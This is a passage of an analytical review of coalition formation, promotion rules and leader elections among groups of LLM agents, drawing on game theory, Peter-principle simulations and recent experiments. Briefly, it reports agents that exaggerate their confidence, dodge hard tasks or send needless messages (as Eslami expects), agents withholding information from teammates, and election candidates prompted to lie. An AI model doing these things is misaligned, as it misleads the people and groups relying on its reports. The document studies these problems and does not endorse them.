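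| Needs approval | Free | An army of volunteers | All three together (8) |
| Needs approval | Needs approval | A criminal organisation | ab with c alone (9); ac with b alone (8); all three together (8) |

The strictest rules can keep agents in a poor arrangement. When a is working with c, a would rather join b, and b would welcome it. But c refuses to let a go because c would drop from 3 to 2.

Changing how the members share can also help. If a newcomer received only what it added, c would get 1 for joining ab and would stay out even with free entry. A more common rule, the Shapley value, pays each member the average of what it adds over every order in which the members could arrive. c adds 2 if it comes first, 4 after a alone, 3 after b alone and 1 if it comes last, which averages 2.17 over the six orders. That is more than the 2 c earns by itself, so c would join.

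### Whether LLM agents form stable groups

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, applied the theory to language models. Their agents have scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group's value is the average of its members' best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for a group of k agents, and the members share it equally. Their first theorem states that a Nash-stable partition exists, and that a fast procedure can find it, under four assumptions:

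- For any agent, two possible groups offer either the same share or shares that differ by at least some gap δ.
- Any move that benefits the agent making it also raises the total value of the partition.
- Replacing a member with one who is at least as good in every skill never lowers a group's value.
- An agent always prefers the better of two groups if the shares differ by more than its margin of error ε, and ε is less than half of δ.

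The proof is that every move raises the total, and the total can't rise for ever, so eventually no agent wants to move.

The theorem depends mainly on the second assumption. This assumption fails in the three-agent example, where c gains by joining ab while the total falls. When it holds, the best partition is Nash-stable, because no move away from it could raise the total. The theorem therefore rules out the conflict between c and the pair by assumption. Without that assumption, there may be no Nash-stable partition. In an example from the paper, a strong agent earns 0.85 alone, a weak one earns 0.25 alone, and together they get about 0.32 each. The weak agent joins the strong one, the strong one leaves, and this repeats forever. The cycle would end if agents had the right to refuse newcomers.

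Guo and colleagues then ran an experiment with six agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. In each episode the agents received a question and could regroup before answering it. At most one agent moved per round, and regrouping ended when no agent chose to move or after 30 rounds. Each group then answered by majority vote. Each condition ran 200 questions twice, for 400 episodes.

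The standard prompt asked an agent which group it preferred, and the chain-of-thought prompt asked it to reason step by step first. The third prompt, Coalition-of-Thought, told the agent to compare the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate each group's performance and weigh the overhead of coordination before choosing.

| Prompt | Episodes ending in a stable partition | Accuracy of answers | Same choice when asked again |
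|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.8% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Chain of thought | 58.4% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.81 | 0.86 |

For comparison, random groups were stable 28.3 per cent of the time, with an accuracy of 0.58. Taking a majority vote over several chains of thought gave 62.7 per cent stability and an accuracy of 0.77, so an agent can get some of the benefit of Coalition-of-Thought without game theory.

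More stable groups weren't always more accurate. With Coalition-of-Thought, populations made up only of Claude agents reached stability more often than mixed ones (81.2 per cent against 73.2) but answered less accurately (0.74 against 0.81). Stability fell as the population grew, from 82.3 per cent with four agents to 57.2 per cent with ten. Guo and colleagues suggest that a two-level hierarchy may be necessary above about 15 agents. Checking one partition for stability takes about 30 model calls. The accuracy figures can't show whether letting agents choose their groups justifies these extra calls, because Guo and colleagues didn't compare their groups with a single agent or with a fixed team of all six.

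A more serious problem is that Guo and colleagues checked stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, not by applying the value formula. With the published scores, the formula gives every agent more than 0.5 alone and less than 0.2 in any group, so the only Nash-stable partition is the one in which every agent is alone. Yet the six agents formed 2.8 groups on average. The 73.2 per cent therefore measures how often agents said they were content where they were, and in most of these episodes the partition can't have been Nash-stable under the formula.

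The theorem doesn't cover these agents either, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. They put the gap δ at about 0.08, which allows an error of up to 0.04, but they measured errors of 0.14 to 0.22. The allowed error should probably be even smaller, because by their formula the first GPT-4 agent's share changes by only about 0.003 if it pairs with a Claude agent instead of the other GPT-4 agent.

The paper's main theoretical result is a second theorem, which covers agents with larger errors. It gives a minimum probability of stability based on how consistently agents choose. This bound is 35 per cent, well below the observed rate, but the calculation uses a factor of 0.90 estimated from the experiment itself. Using the theoretical minimum for that factor lowers the bound to about 15 per cent, which is too low to be much of a test.

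### Charging for each agent and each channel

In *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026), a coordinator called a router chooses one group for each task, instead of the agents choosing for themselves. The group's value is the expected quality of its work minus penalties for delay, risk and duplicated effort. The router then subtracts a price for each agent it activates and, in the full model, a price for each pair of agents that can exchange messages. For five agents that can all message one another, it subtracts five agent prices and ten pair prices, even if one of them could do the task alone.

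The router starts with no active agents and repeatedly evaluates the agent that would add the most value. It activates that agent if the gain outweighs the extra tokens and delay, and otherwise stops. For example, it adds a reviewer to a planner and a programmer only if catching the likely errors is worth the tokens and time the reviewer would use.

Eslami tested this rule in a simulation without language models, using eight programmed agents, six skills and 500 tasks. Eight agents can form only 256 groups (counting the empty one), so the best group was easy to find for comparison.

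| Policy | Average number of agents | Share of the best possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Activate everyone | 8.00 | 38.8% |
| Random group | 4.46 | 67.1% |
| Router | 1.96 | 99.5% |

The simulation included penalties for agents and for duplicated work but not for individual channels, so it did not test how well penalising communication would work. Eslami also concedes that the design of the set-up made it almost inevitable that small groups would be favoured. The agents were specialists with little overlap, and the penalty for duplicated work grew with every pair of agents in the group.

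The router did worse when certain pairs of agents earned a bonus for working together. Its result fell to as low as 66 per cent of the best value because it evaluates agents one at a time. Suppose a programmer and a tester, each with a price of 0.05, would each add 0.03 alone but 0.50 together. The router rejects whichever it evaluates first, so it never forms the pair. This is a significant weakness, since complementary agents are a major reason to form a group.

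Errors in the estimated values also made the router's choices worse. At the highest noise level in the simulation, the router got 79 per cent of the best value and chose the best group only 3.5 per cent of the time, down from 87.5 per cent without noise. Many groups were nearly as good as the best one, so most of its mistakes lost little value.

Eslami's guarantees don't cover this router. The most relevant one ensures at least half of the best possible value on average, but it applies only to a different algorithm that considers removing agents as well as adding them. It also requires that no group has a negative value and that an agent never adds more value to a larger group than to a smaller one within it. Bonuses for pairs violate the second requirement.

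The router chooses a group once, before the work starts, despite the word "dynamic" in the title. Eslami sketches a version that would regroup during a task based on progress, disagreement and the remaining budget, but leaves it to future work because credit is hard to assign. If a group changes four times and then succeeds, it is hard to tell which change helped, and a router needs that information to learn from results. Regrouping LLM agents would also bring the loss that Anchan and Sen measured at each handoff, because a newcomer has to learn what the group has already done. In practice, groups of agents in one large mathematics project have already split and refocused while the work went on.

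### Do LLM agents have the right kind of preferences?

A hedonic game requires each agent to have a settled ranking of the groups it could belong to. Under the standard prompt, Guo and colleagues' agents repeated their choices only 64 per cent of the time. The best prompt raised this to 86 per cent, but only when the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, was zero. At a temperature of 1, consistency fell to 51 per cent and stability to 41.5 per cent.

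Even a consistent answer may not express a preference in the theory's sense. In economics, c joins ab because it wants the extra 0.67. An LLM agent has no use for its share unless someone provides one, and the agents in the experiment compared groups because they were prompted to. The Coalition-of-Thought prompt also supplied the skill scores and the considerations to weigh. The agents' choices may therefore show more about how models follow instructions than about which groups they would seek unprompted.

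If one owner runs all the agents, stability hardly matters. The owner can put a and b together and leave c alone, and c has no reason to object. Stability matters when agents act for different owners who keep their own earnings, as with personal assistants that negotiate for different users. But such agents may also misreport what they want or can do. Guo and colleagues assume that agents answer honestly, while Eslami expects self-interested agents to exaggerate their confidence, avoid difficult tasks and send needless messages to look useful. Neither paper tests a way to prevent such behaviour.

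### Who knows what a group is worth?

Taguelmimt and colleagues' algorithm needs the value of every possible group before it starts. For 20 agents, trying out each group for one minute would take about two years, while the search itself takes one second. One trial per group wouldn't be enough either, because LLM agents perform differently from one attempt to the next. Skipping some groups isn't safe, because a group left out could be worth far more than all the others, as Sandholm and colleagues point out.

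The usual shortcut is to predict a group's value from its members' individual scores. Guo and colleagues' formula uses the best member's score in each skill, but their groups answered by majority vote, so two weaker members could outvote the expert. Such a formula also can't capture whether two particular agents work unusually well together or keep misunderstanding each other. Eslami's simulation suggests that a router can tolerate moderate errors in these predictions, but Eslami leaves measuring how large the errors are for real agents to a later study.

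The theory also assumes that a group's value doesn't depend on what the other groups do. Sandholm and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when groups share resources or have conflicting goals. In the invoicing job, a group that changes the database can break the work of the group writing the invoice page, even if each does its own task well.

A manager could instead estimate a group's value from past results, as the reputation systems described earlier do for single agents. But 20 agents can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a group that dissolves after one job leaves only one result. Keeping groups together longer would give better estimates but would sacrifice some of the flexibility that makes temporary groups attractive.

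## Simulations of promotion and demotion

A group that stays together builds up a record of how well each agent works, which it can use to promote the best. Laurence Peter, a Canadian psychologist, and Raymond Hull described a risk of promoting this way in a satirical book in 1969. According to their Peter principle, organisations keep promoting people who do well until they reach a job they do badly, and then leave them there. The argument assumes that the higher job needs different skills. Researchers have tested it mainly in simulations of human organisations that represent each worker with only a few numbers.

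### When promoting the best backfires

Suppose a group needs a manager and can promote either a worker rated 9 out of 10 or one rated 1. Whoever goes up leaves a gap, which a recruit rated 5 on average will fill. Promoting the 9 therefore costs the lower level 4 points, and promoting the 1 gains it 4. If skill doesn't carry over to the new job, either worker will manage at 5 on average. If it carries over fully, the new manager keeps its old rating. Let the manager's rating count w times as much as a worker's:

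| | Skill doesn't carry over | Skill carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Promote the 9 | 5w − 4 | 9w − 4 |
| Promote the 1 | 5w + 4 | w + 4 |

Without carry-over, promoting the worst worker is better by 8 points for any value of w. With carry-over, promoting the best worker is better when 9w − 4 exceeds w + 4, which is when w is greater than 1. This is probably true in most groups, since a manager's mistakes affect several workers.

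Often only some of the skill will carry over. If promoted workers keep a share c of their distance from the average of 5, the worker with skill 9 will manage at 5 + 4c and the worker with skill 1 at 5 − 4c. Promoting the best worker then beats promoting the worst when c × w exceeds 1, where w is how many times as much the manager counts as a worker. If c is one half, the manager has to count more than twice as much as a worker.

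### A pyramid of 160 positions

*The Peter Principle Revisited* (Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo, 2009) simulates an organisation shaped like a pyramid, with six levels, from 81 positions at the bottom to one at the top. Each member has only an age and a competence between 1 and 10, which averages 7 at the start. Every year, members who are over 60 or have a competence below 4 leave. The organisation fills each gap by promoting a member from the level just below, and recruits newcomers at the bottom. Its efficiency is the total competence of its members, with higher levels counting more, as a percentage of the maximum.

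Under the "common sense" assumption, promoted members keep their competence, plus or minus at most one point. Under the "Peter hypothesis", their competence in the new position is random, like a new recruit's. Each combination of rule and assumption was simulated for 1,000 steps from 50 different starting populations, with an initial efficiency of about 70 per cent.

| Who goes up | Change in efficiency if skill carries over | Change if it doesn't |
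|---|---|---|
| The best | +9% | −10% |
| The worst | −5% | +12% |
| Someone at random | +2% | +1% |
| The best 47% of the time, otherwise the worst | +1.5% | +1.5% |

Pluchino and colleagues conclude that an organisation that doesn't know which assumption holds should promote at random or promote a mix of the best and worst members. The work won the 2010 Ig Nobel Prize for management, a humorous award for real research. But the advice suits only an organisation that wants above all to avoid a loss. One that thought both assumptions equally likely and cared about the average result would promote the worst, for an average gain of 3.5 per cent. It is also doubtful whether random promotion improved anything. Efficiency rose by about 2 per cent in the first few steps under every rule, as the organisation replaced members whose competence had started below 4, and random promotion ended with no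 larger gain.

The simulation gives the size of these gains and losses, but their direction follows almost directly from the assumptions. Under the Peter hypothesis, an agent's competence after promotion averages 7, whether it was 9 or 5 before.

The loss also depends on how many candidates compete. In *Efficient Promotion Strategies in Hierarchical Organizations*, Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo (2011) allowed only a departed manager's direct subordinates to fill the vacancy. With three subordinates per manager, and when skill did not carry over to the new post, the advantage of random promotion over promoting the best shrank from about 8 per cent to 4. The best of three subordinates is usually less outstanding than the best of a whole level, so the organisation loses less by promoting that person. When skill did carry over, even a small share of random promotions lowered efficiency.

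### Jobs that overlap

Most jobs share some skills with the next job up. Rajguru, Churchill and Graham (2025) modelled this overlap in *The Peter Principle Revisited* (a different paper with the same main title). They gave each of 100,000 simulated workers a random score from 0 to 1 for each of four skills: technical, management, compliance (following regulations) and soft skills. A worker's performance is a weighted average of the four scores, and the weight shifts from technical to managerial skills over five levels. The table gives the weights in per cent, with the skills in the order above.

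| Level | Share of positions | Sharp change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90, 0, 0, 10 | 90, 0, 0, 10 |
| 2 | 25% | 50, 30, 0, 20 | 80, 10, 0, 10 |
| 3 | 20% | 0, 50, 30, 20 | 65, 15, 10, 10 |
| 4 | 10% | 0, 70, 10, 20 | 40, 20, 20, 20 |
| 5 | 5% | 0, 80, 10, 10 | 20, 40, 30, 10 |

Some workers leave at random at each step, and new workers join only at the bottom. The basic rules promote workers by merit (the highest performance in the current job), by length of service, by a mixture of 70 per cent merit and 30 per cent service, or at random.

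Two further rules promote by merit but add a remedy. Under selective demotion, a worker whose performance falls by 0.05 or more on promotion is sent back and cannot be promoted again during the run. The next best worker is promoted instead. Training immediately raises every promoted worker's technical and management skills. A skill of C rises by C(1 − C), so 0.5 becomes 0.75 and 0.9 becomes 0.99. The other two skills stay the same.

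Average performance started at 0.548 with the sharp change and 0.481 with the gradual one. After 100 steps, in a single run, it had changed as follows:

| Rule | Sharp change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | +0.06% | +21.75% |
| Length of service | −3.13% | +8.02% |
| Mixture | −0.26% | +20.45% |
| Random | −2.36% | +9.00% |
| Merit with demotion | +3.81% | +21.13% |
| Merit with training | +8.65% | +31.71% |

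Promotion on merit worked better than random promotion in both settings. With the sharp change, it did so even though 88 per cent of merit promotions lowered the promoted worker's performance, compared with 52 per cent of random ones. For example, one simulated worker with excellent technical skills performed at 0.98 on the first level, then at 0.88, 0.81 and 0.76 on the next three. Each promotion counts as a case of the Peter principle, but an average recruit would have managed only about 0.5 in any of those jobs. A fall in a worker's own performance is therefore a poor measure of the harm to the organisation.

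These results are consistent with the earlier simulation, in which random promotion did best when no skills carried over from one level to the next. Here, neighbouring levels share at least half of their weights even with the sharp change, so merit promotion always selects partly for skills that the next job needs.

Demotion helped with the sharp change because it made each promotion a trial. It returned technical specialists to jobs they did well and made room for workers who could manage. With the gradual change, there were fewer bad promotions to reverse, and demotion ended slightly below promotion by merit alone.

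Training produced larger gains than demotion in both settings, but the comparison favours training because it adds skill for free, whereas demotion only moves existing skill. Rajguru and colleagues didn't simulate the same training without promotion, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra skill alone. Training also failed when the new job needed a skill it didn't cover. The score of one worker with almost no compliance skill fell from 0.91 to 0.64 on reaching the third level, although training had raised the worker's management skill to the maximum. Rajguru and colleagues suggest combining training and demotion but didn't simulate this.

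In the model, promoting the best performers can be the better rule even when most promotions lower the promoted worker's performance, and demotion becomes more useful as jobs differ more. The model is built on the assumptions that training works, that the organisation can measure performance immediately and without error, and that demotion has no downside.

### Does a good worker make a good coordinator?

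Rajguru and colleagues cite some direct evidence from people, a 2019 study by Benson, Li and Shue of sales staff at more than 200 firms. The firms often promoted their top sellers, who then did worse as managers than colleagues chosen for managerial potential. The evidence for LLM agents is less direct.

*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested managing separately from other skills by putting twelve models in turn in charge of the same pool of workers. The manager could read only text and only some of the files, so it had to create workers, decide what each could access, and combine their results. The groups completed between 34.5 and 74.4 per cent of 258 rounds of work, and all but one completed at least 56.6 per cent. Even the best managers gave workers access to more than twice as many files as the workers used.

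One of these tests was in effect a promotion from within, because Gemma 4 31B managed a pool in which two of the three types of worker ran on the same model. It completed 56.6 per cent of the rounds, the second-lowest result, and ten outside models did better. A designer who can appoint any model as coordinator therefore has little reason to choose only among the current workers. But Xiong and colleagues didn't test the other models as workers, so their results can't show whether good workers make good managers.

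Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, compared how well models do alone with how much they add to a group, measured by how far the group's score fell when each model was removed. In 12 of 15 combinations of model pool and type of collaboration, they found no significant relation between solo performance and contribution to the group, and in the other three the relation was weak. This is a reason for caution about promoting models on their solo scores, but the study concerns members rather than coordinators. The method also gives a strong model little credit if another strong model can make up for its absence, and each pool contained only three to eight models.

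Agents may also cooperate poorly for reasons unrelated to ability. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents built on several widely used models withheld information from one another, even though they understood the task and were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Such an agent could have an excellent record on its own work and still be a poor choice to coordinate others.

The other number in the worked example, w, may be large for LLM agents. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the coordinator and the workers separately on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require tools. A group built entirely on a model with 8 billion parameters scored 12.7 per cent. Letting the workers reason before acting raised the score to 15.8 per cent, and letting the coordinator do so raised it to 23.0 per cent. With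 the coordinator reasoning, replacing the workers with much smaller or larger ones changed the score by less than a percentage point. If w were 5, promoting the best worker would improve the group's performance as long as more than a fifth of that worker's skill carried over to the new role.

A stronger coordinator didn't always raise the score, however. When every agent reasoned, groups with a 32-billion-parameter coordinator scored between 21.2 and 23.6 per cent, while the group built entirely on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 24.8 per cent.

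### What copying changes

The drawback of promoting the 9 in the worked example is the gap it leaves. With LLM agents, a designer can avoid this by copying the agent and making the copy the manager, while the original keeps its old job. *AOrchestra* (2026), for example, defines both the coordinator and the workers by four things (instructions, context, tools and a model), and the coordinator creates workers as it needs them.

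If a copy of an agent becomes the manager, the lower level loses nothing, because the original stays there. Without carry-over, it makes no difference which agent the designer copies. With any carry-over, even if w is small, copying the best agent is better. Promoting the worst agent also loses its only advantage, which was to remove a bad worker from the lower level. The designer can instead switch off the agent rated 1 and replace it with another copy of the agent rated 9, which gains 8 points.

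Copying doesn't solve the Peter principle's other problem, that a good worker may be a poor manager. If the agent rated 9 as a worker rates only 5 as a manager, so will its copy, and the group loses 3w points if it could have had a manager rated 8. Copies of a good agent may also work badly together. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that models that were good at solving mazes alone did worse when paired with identical copies of themselves. And some agents can't be copied usefully, such as one that holds the only permission to change a database or one that belongs to someone else.

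Copies of one model have the same ability, so the best record among them may reflect little more than luck or easier tasks. Luck also plays a part when candidates differ in ability. Rajguru and colleagues report that the economist Edward Lazear therefore advised firms to set a higher bar for promotion than the job requires.

### Demotion and training for LLM agents

Demoting a person can cause resentment, and someone who returns to an old job may need retraining. No one has shown that LLM agents have either problem. A designer can restore an agent's old instructions and, if its notes as coordinator get in the way, start it with a clean context window. The group still has to pass on what the outgoing coordinator knew, and Anchan and Sen's experiments suggest that some of it will be lost.

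The greater difficulty is knowing when to demote an agent. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60 per cent of jobs both before and after its promotion, and the group checks its success rate after 20 jobs. About 40 per cent of the time, that rate will be 55 per cent or lower by chance. A rule that demotes agents after a fall of five percentage points would then demote it, and under Rajguru and colleagues' version it could never be promoted again. The group would have to observe four times as many jobs to halve the random error, and a bad coordinator would stay in charge during that time.

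Testing candidates before appointing them avoids some of this loss. *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that gives each model the same 48 test questions, twelve in each of four areas, and uses the results to decide which roles to activate. Human firms can rarely test every candidate so easily. But using such a test to choose a manager would repeat the mistake of judging candidates by other work, unless the test included coordination.

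For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to training after promotion is a better prompt. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared pairs of agents, each holding part of the information, with a single agent that had both parts. Across eleven models, 80 to 86 per cent of the loss from working in pairs came from coordination rather than from the difficulty of combining the information, and changing the prompt recovered a substantial part of the loss. The pairs had no manager, so a better prompt might help a new coordinator less. But a prompt costs far less than a management course, and every copy of the agent can use it.

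### Measuring what carries over

An experiment could measure c and w for LLM agents, which the simulations can't do. Researchers would test a varied set of models on the same tasks with equal token budgets, first as a worker under a fixed coordinator and then as the coordinator of fixed workers. Xiong and colleagues' benchmark already tests models as coordinators. To test them as workers, researchers could adapt Feng and colleagues' method by replacing one worker at a time with an average one. Comparing each model's two scores would give c, and comparing the group's gain from a better coordinator with its gain from a better worker would give w.

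If c were near zero, designers should ignore agents' records as workers and test candidates directly on coordinating. If c × w were well above 1, promoting the best worker would make sense even for agents that can't be copied.

A comparison of models would still leave out what an agent learns on the job. In the invoicing example, the agent that has worked on the database may be the best coordinator because it knows which other parts depend on the database, even if all six agents run on the same model. To measure that advantage, researchers would have to compare an experienced agent with a new agent running on the same model in the same position. Some researchers have already run experiments in which LLM agents gain or lose rank. These experiments test a whole promotion rule at once.

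## Experiments with elected leaders and with rank earned by contribution

In some experiments, LLM agents elect a leader, while in others, software scores each agent's work and gives the best scorers more influence. An early test of voting was *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2024), by Xudong Guo, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues (not the Guo and colleagues who studied coalitions). Their agents did chores together in a simulated home. Teams finished sooner when the researchers appointed a leader, and GPT-4 teams did better still when they elected one. The test used teams of about three agents and only a handful of chores, so it gives little idea of how much elections help in general.

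### Elections in a shared-resource game

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) ran 640 simulations of a game in which agents share a renewable resource, like the fish in a lake. The stock can hold 100 units. In each cycle, every agent privately decides how much to take, and the remainder then multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3. At the average factor of 2, eight agents can take 6.25 units each from a full stock, because the 50 units they leave grow back to 100. The game lasts six cycles but ends early if the stock nearly runs out. If the agents take everything in the first cycle, they get 100 units between them and nothing afterwards.

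In groups that hold elections, four of the eight agents are candidates, each with a personality set by its prompt. An altruist serves the group even to its own detriment, a prosocial agent tries to maximise the group's harvest, an individualist tries to maximise its own, and a competitor also wants the others to get less. At the start of every cycle, each candidate writes a policy, and the four remaining agents, which have neutral prompts, vote. The winner sees what each agent actually harvested, writes a report and opens the discussion. It can't limit anyone's harvest or punish anyone for it, so it has no authority link to the others. Its influence comes from its policy and from information the others lack.

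Across three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 per cent more in total than leaderless groups and survived 128.6 per cent longer. Compared with groups under a fixed leader, the gains were 16.7 and 35.5 per cent. The fixed leaders varied a great deal, as the results for eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful show:

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived | Runs that survived |
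|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Fixed competitor | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |
| Fixed individualist | 165 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Fixed altruist | 182 | 5.2 | 80% |
| Fixed prosocial agent | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Average of the fixed leaders | 167 | 3.8 | 53% |
| Elected (average of three mixes of candidates) | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |

Here, elections did better than appointing one of the four types at random but worse than appointing the prosocial agent. Elections therefore help only when the designer doesn't already know which agent will lead well. In that case, as Faulkner and colleagues point out, they reduce the risk of being stuck with a bad leader.

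The voters mostly avoided that risk. When there was one candidate of each type, the prosocial and altruistic candidates typically received three to four votes per cycle, while competitors often received none. Elections protected the group less when most candidates were selfish and the prompt allowed lying. With two individualists, one competitor and one prosocial candidate, GPT-4o groups survived 3.9 cycles under the truthful prompt but 1.8 under the deceptive one, about as long as groups without a leader.

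The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because the groups also had different members. A group with elections contained four agents with strong personalities, a group with a fixed leader contained one, and a leaderless group contained none. An altruist that takes very little helps to preserve the stock whether or not it is elected. Choosing the leader at random from the same four candidates would have shown how much the vote itself contributed, but none of the eight set-ups did this.

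With 20 GPT-4.1 agents, the groups with mostly selfish candidates surprisingly harvested more than those under a fixed prosocial leader (207 units compared with 173), and both kinds of group survived all six cycles. Under the prosocial leader, the agents took only about 29 units per cycle in total, although a full stock could supply 50. The other groups probably harvested more because their members included the selfish candidates, who took some of what the others were leaving in the lake.

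The best type of leader may also depend on the game. Faulkner and colleagues cite an earlier study of Port of Mars, a game in which agents must keep a colony alive. In that study, colonies generally survived better under less altruistic leaders, perhaps because these leaders pressed the others harder to contribute.

### Robots that elect a leader once

In *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), robots elect a leader before they start work. The teams combine up to four types of robot: a fixed arm, a mobile base, a mobile arm and a drone. Each robot describes its abilities, proposes a division of labour and gives a campaign speech, and then all of them vote. If the vote is tied, they see the count and vote again. After three rounds without a winner, a separate language model chooses the leader. About 80 per cent of elections produced a leader in the first round, and fewer than 4 per cent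 needed the separate model.

The leader's plan guides the team, but each robot chooses its own actions. From time to time the robots report their progress and the leader revises the plan. The leader keeps its position until the task ends.

Having a leader helped. With a small model that Yu and colleagues had trained for these tasks, teams succeeded as follows:

| Condition | With a leader | Without a leader |
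|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes during the task | 85% | 72% |
| The goal changes | 80% | 60% |
| Part of the area becomes off limits | 98% | 89% |
| A robot joins | 87% | 75% |
| A robot drops out | 79% | 75% |

Some of the difference may come from training. The model learned from examples collected within the same framework, where prompts name a leader and give its plan, so it may have performed poorly on prompts without this information.

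The choice of leader seemed to matter much less. Yu and colleagues repeated a packing task with half the votes replaced by random ones. Success fell from 83 to 78 per cent in teams with two types of robot, a difference of one trial in 18. It fell by about one percentage point with three types and stayed at 100 per cent with four. When the goal changed during the task, random votes made no difference to the success rate. But random votes don't always change the winner, and Yu and colleagues don't report how often they did. A stronger test would have put the robot with the fewest votes in charge.

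The effect may have been small partly because all the robots in a team ran on the same model, so they could probably plan about equally well. The mobile arm won most elections in teams that included it, and the drone often won in the others. The robots thus tended to promote a capable worker, as firms do in the Peter principle, but a poor choice did little harm because the candidates were about equally able to lead.

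The lack of a second election could matter when the leader drops out. Yu and colleagues disconnected robots without warning during some tasks. Teams with three types of robot succeeded 85 per cent of the time after losing the drone, but 63 per cent after losing the mobile arm, their usual leader. For teams with four types, the figures were 93 and 76 per cent. The mobile arm was also the most versatile worker, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from losing the leader rather than the worker. Letting some teams elect a replacement would help to separate the two effects.

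### Agreeing on one leader in a larger network

In both of those experiments, software counts the votes and announces the winner. Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested in *AGENTSNET* whether agents can agree on a leader without such software. Each agent exchanges messages only with its neighbours in a network. After enough rounds for information to travel between any two agents, every agent answers whether it is the leader. The group succeeds only if exactly one agent answers yes.

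The test covered networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 96 per cent of the time, Llama 4 Scout 38 per cent and Claude 3.5 Haiku 19 per cent. If each of n agents ignored the others and answered yes with probability 1/n, exactly one would answer yes about 40 per cent of the time in networks of these sizes. The two weakest models therefore did no better than agents answering at random without communicating.

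Grötschla and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had scored 69 per cent in the smaller networks, in networks of 100 agents. Its success rate fell to nearly zero, while the lottery would still succeed 37 per cent of the time. They ran the largest networks only on this model, and newer models may well succeed at that size.

Every agent has a unique name, so the group could solve the task with a simple rule. Each agent would pass on the alphabetically first name it has heard, and the agent with that name would become leader. The hard part is agreeing on such a rule. In the transcripts, some agents settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and others followed one without telling their neighbours. A designer can avoid this by writing the rule into the software. The group would then have exactly one leader, although the alphabetically first agent may not be a good one.

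### Voting blocs among models

Agents may also vote for reasons unrelated to ability. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) grouped 9 to 25 agents from several model families, such as Gemma and Qwen. In each round, every agent voted for a leader and sent its vote with a short message to two others. The group succeeded if at least three quarters of the votes went to one candidate within 20 rounds, and the agents had no stake in which candidate won.

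The researchers varied only what the agents knew about one another's model family. To find voting blocs, they measured how often an agent's next vote matched a vote it had just received, and grouped agents that often followed one another. They then scored how closely these groups matched the model families, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The score was between 0.02 and 0.08 without family labels, and between 0.24 and 0.53 when agents saw the true families.

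The models were reacting to the labels and not to a family resemblance in one another's writing. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the blocs mostly followed the false ones. Blocs also formed when the labels were only colours, such as teal and coral. They made agreement slower and less likely, as these changes relative to unlabelled groups show:

| Agents | Rounds | Tokens | Chance of success |
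|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +42% | +76% | −4% |
| 12 | +46% | +82% | −14% |
| 25 | +38% | +86% | −15% |

Agents may have voted on the only difference they could see because nothing else distinguished the candidates, whereas voters in the resource game could compare the candidates' policies. Del Giudice and colleagues partly addressed this with a second test, in which the group also had to answer a difficult science question and the elected leader's answer counted as the group's. Voters now had a good reason to prefer some candidates, but blocs still formed. Labelled groups of 9 agents were 9 per cent less likely to answer correctly, and those of 12 were 11 per cent less likely.

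Blocs were stronger in another game, where the group had to vote out members, by a majority of about two thirds each time, until only a few remained. The match between blocs and true labels rose to between 0.55 and 0.76, and labels cut the chance of success by 39 per cent in groups of 12. Any design that demotes agents by a vote of their peers could have the same problem.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents and letting only the coordinating software use them. Agents would still see descriptions of one another's relevant abilities. But a group that ranks agents by their record needs to recognise each agent from one job to the next, and a lasting name could itself become a label if several agents shared it. Giving each agent its own name avoids this, as does keeping the records in software that the voters can't see.

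### Scores from peers and from a trained coordinator

Rank can also depend on how much an agent contributes to the answer. An early method was DyLAN, short for *Dynamic LLM-Agent Network* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), in which agents answer a question over several rounds and rate the answers they received from the previous round. The software then assigns credit, working backwards from the last round. An agent earns more credit if its answer got high ratings, especially from agents that went on to earn a lot of credit themselves.

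Suppose agents A, B and C finish the last round with a third of the credit each, and each divides its share among the answers from the previous round. A's earlier answer gets 50, 60 and 40 per cent of the three shares, B's 30, 30 and 40, and C's 20, 10 and 20, so the agents' importance scores for that round are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The software adds up each agent's scores over all rounds and keeps only the highest scorers for the main task. During a task, a language model can also rank the agents and drop the weakest from later rounds.

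These ratings come from the agents themselves, whereas *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a coordinator on results. At each step, the coordinator looks at the work so far and decides which agent acts next. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, rewards it for good final answers and penalises it for using computing power. Over many tasks, it learns to call useful agents more often and others less. After training, the groups got better results with less computing power, largely because the coordinator settled on compact patterns in which a few agents took repeated turns.

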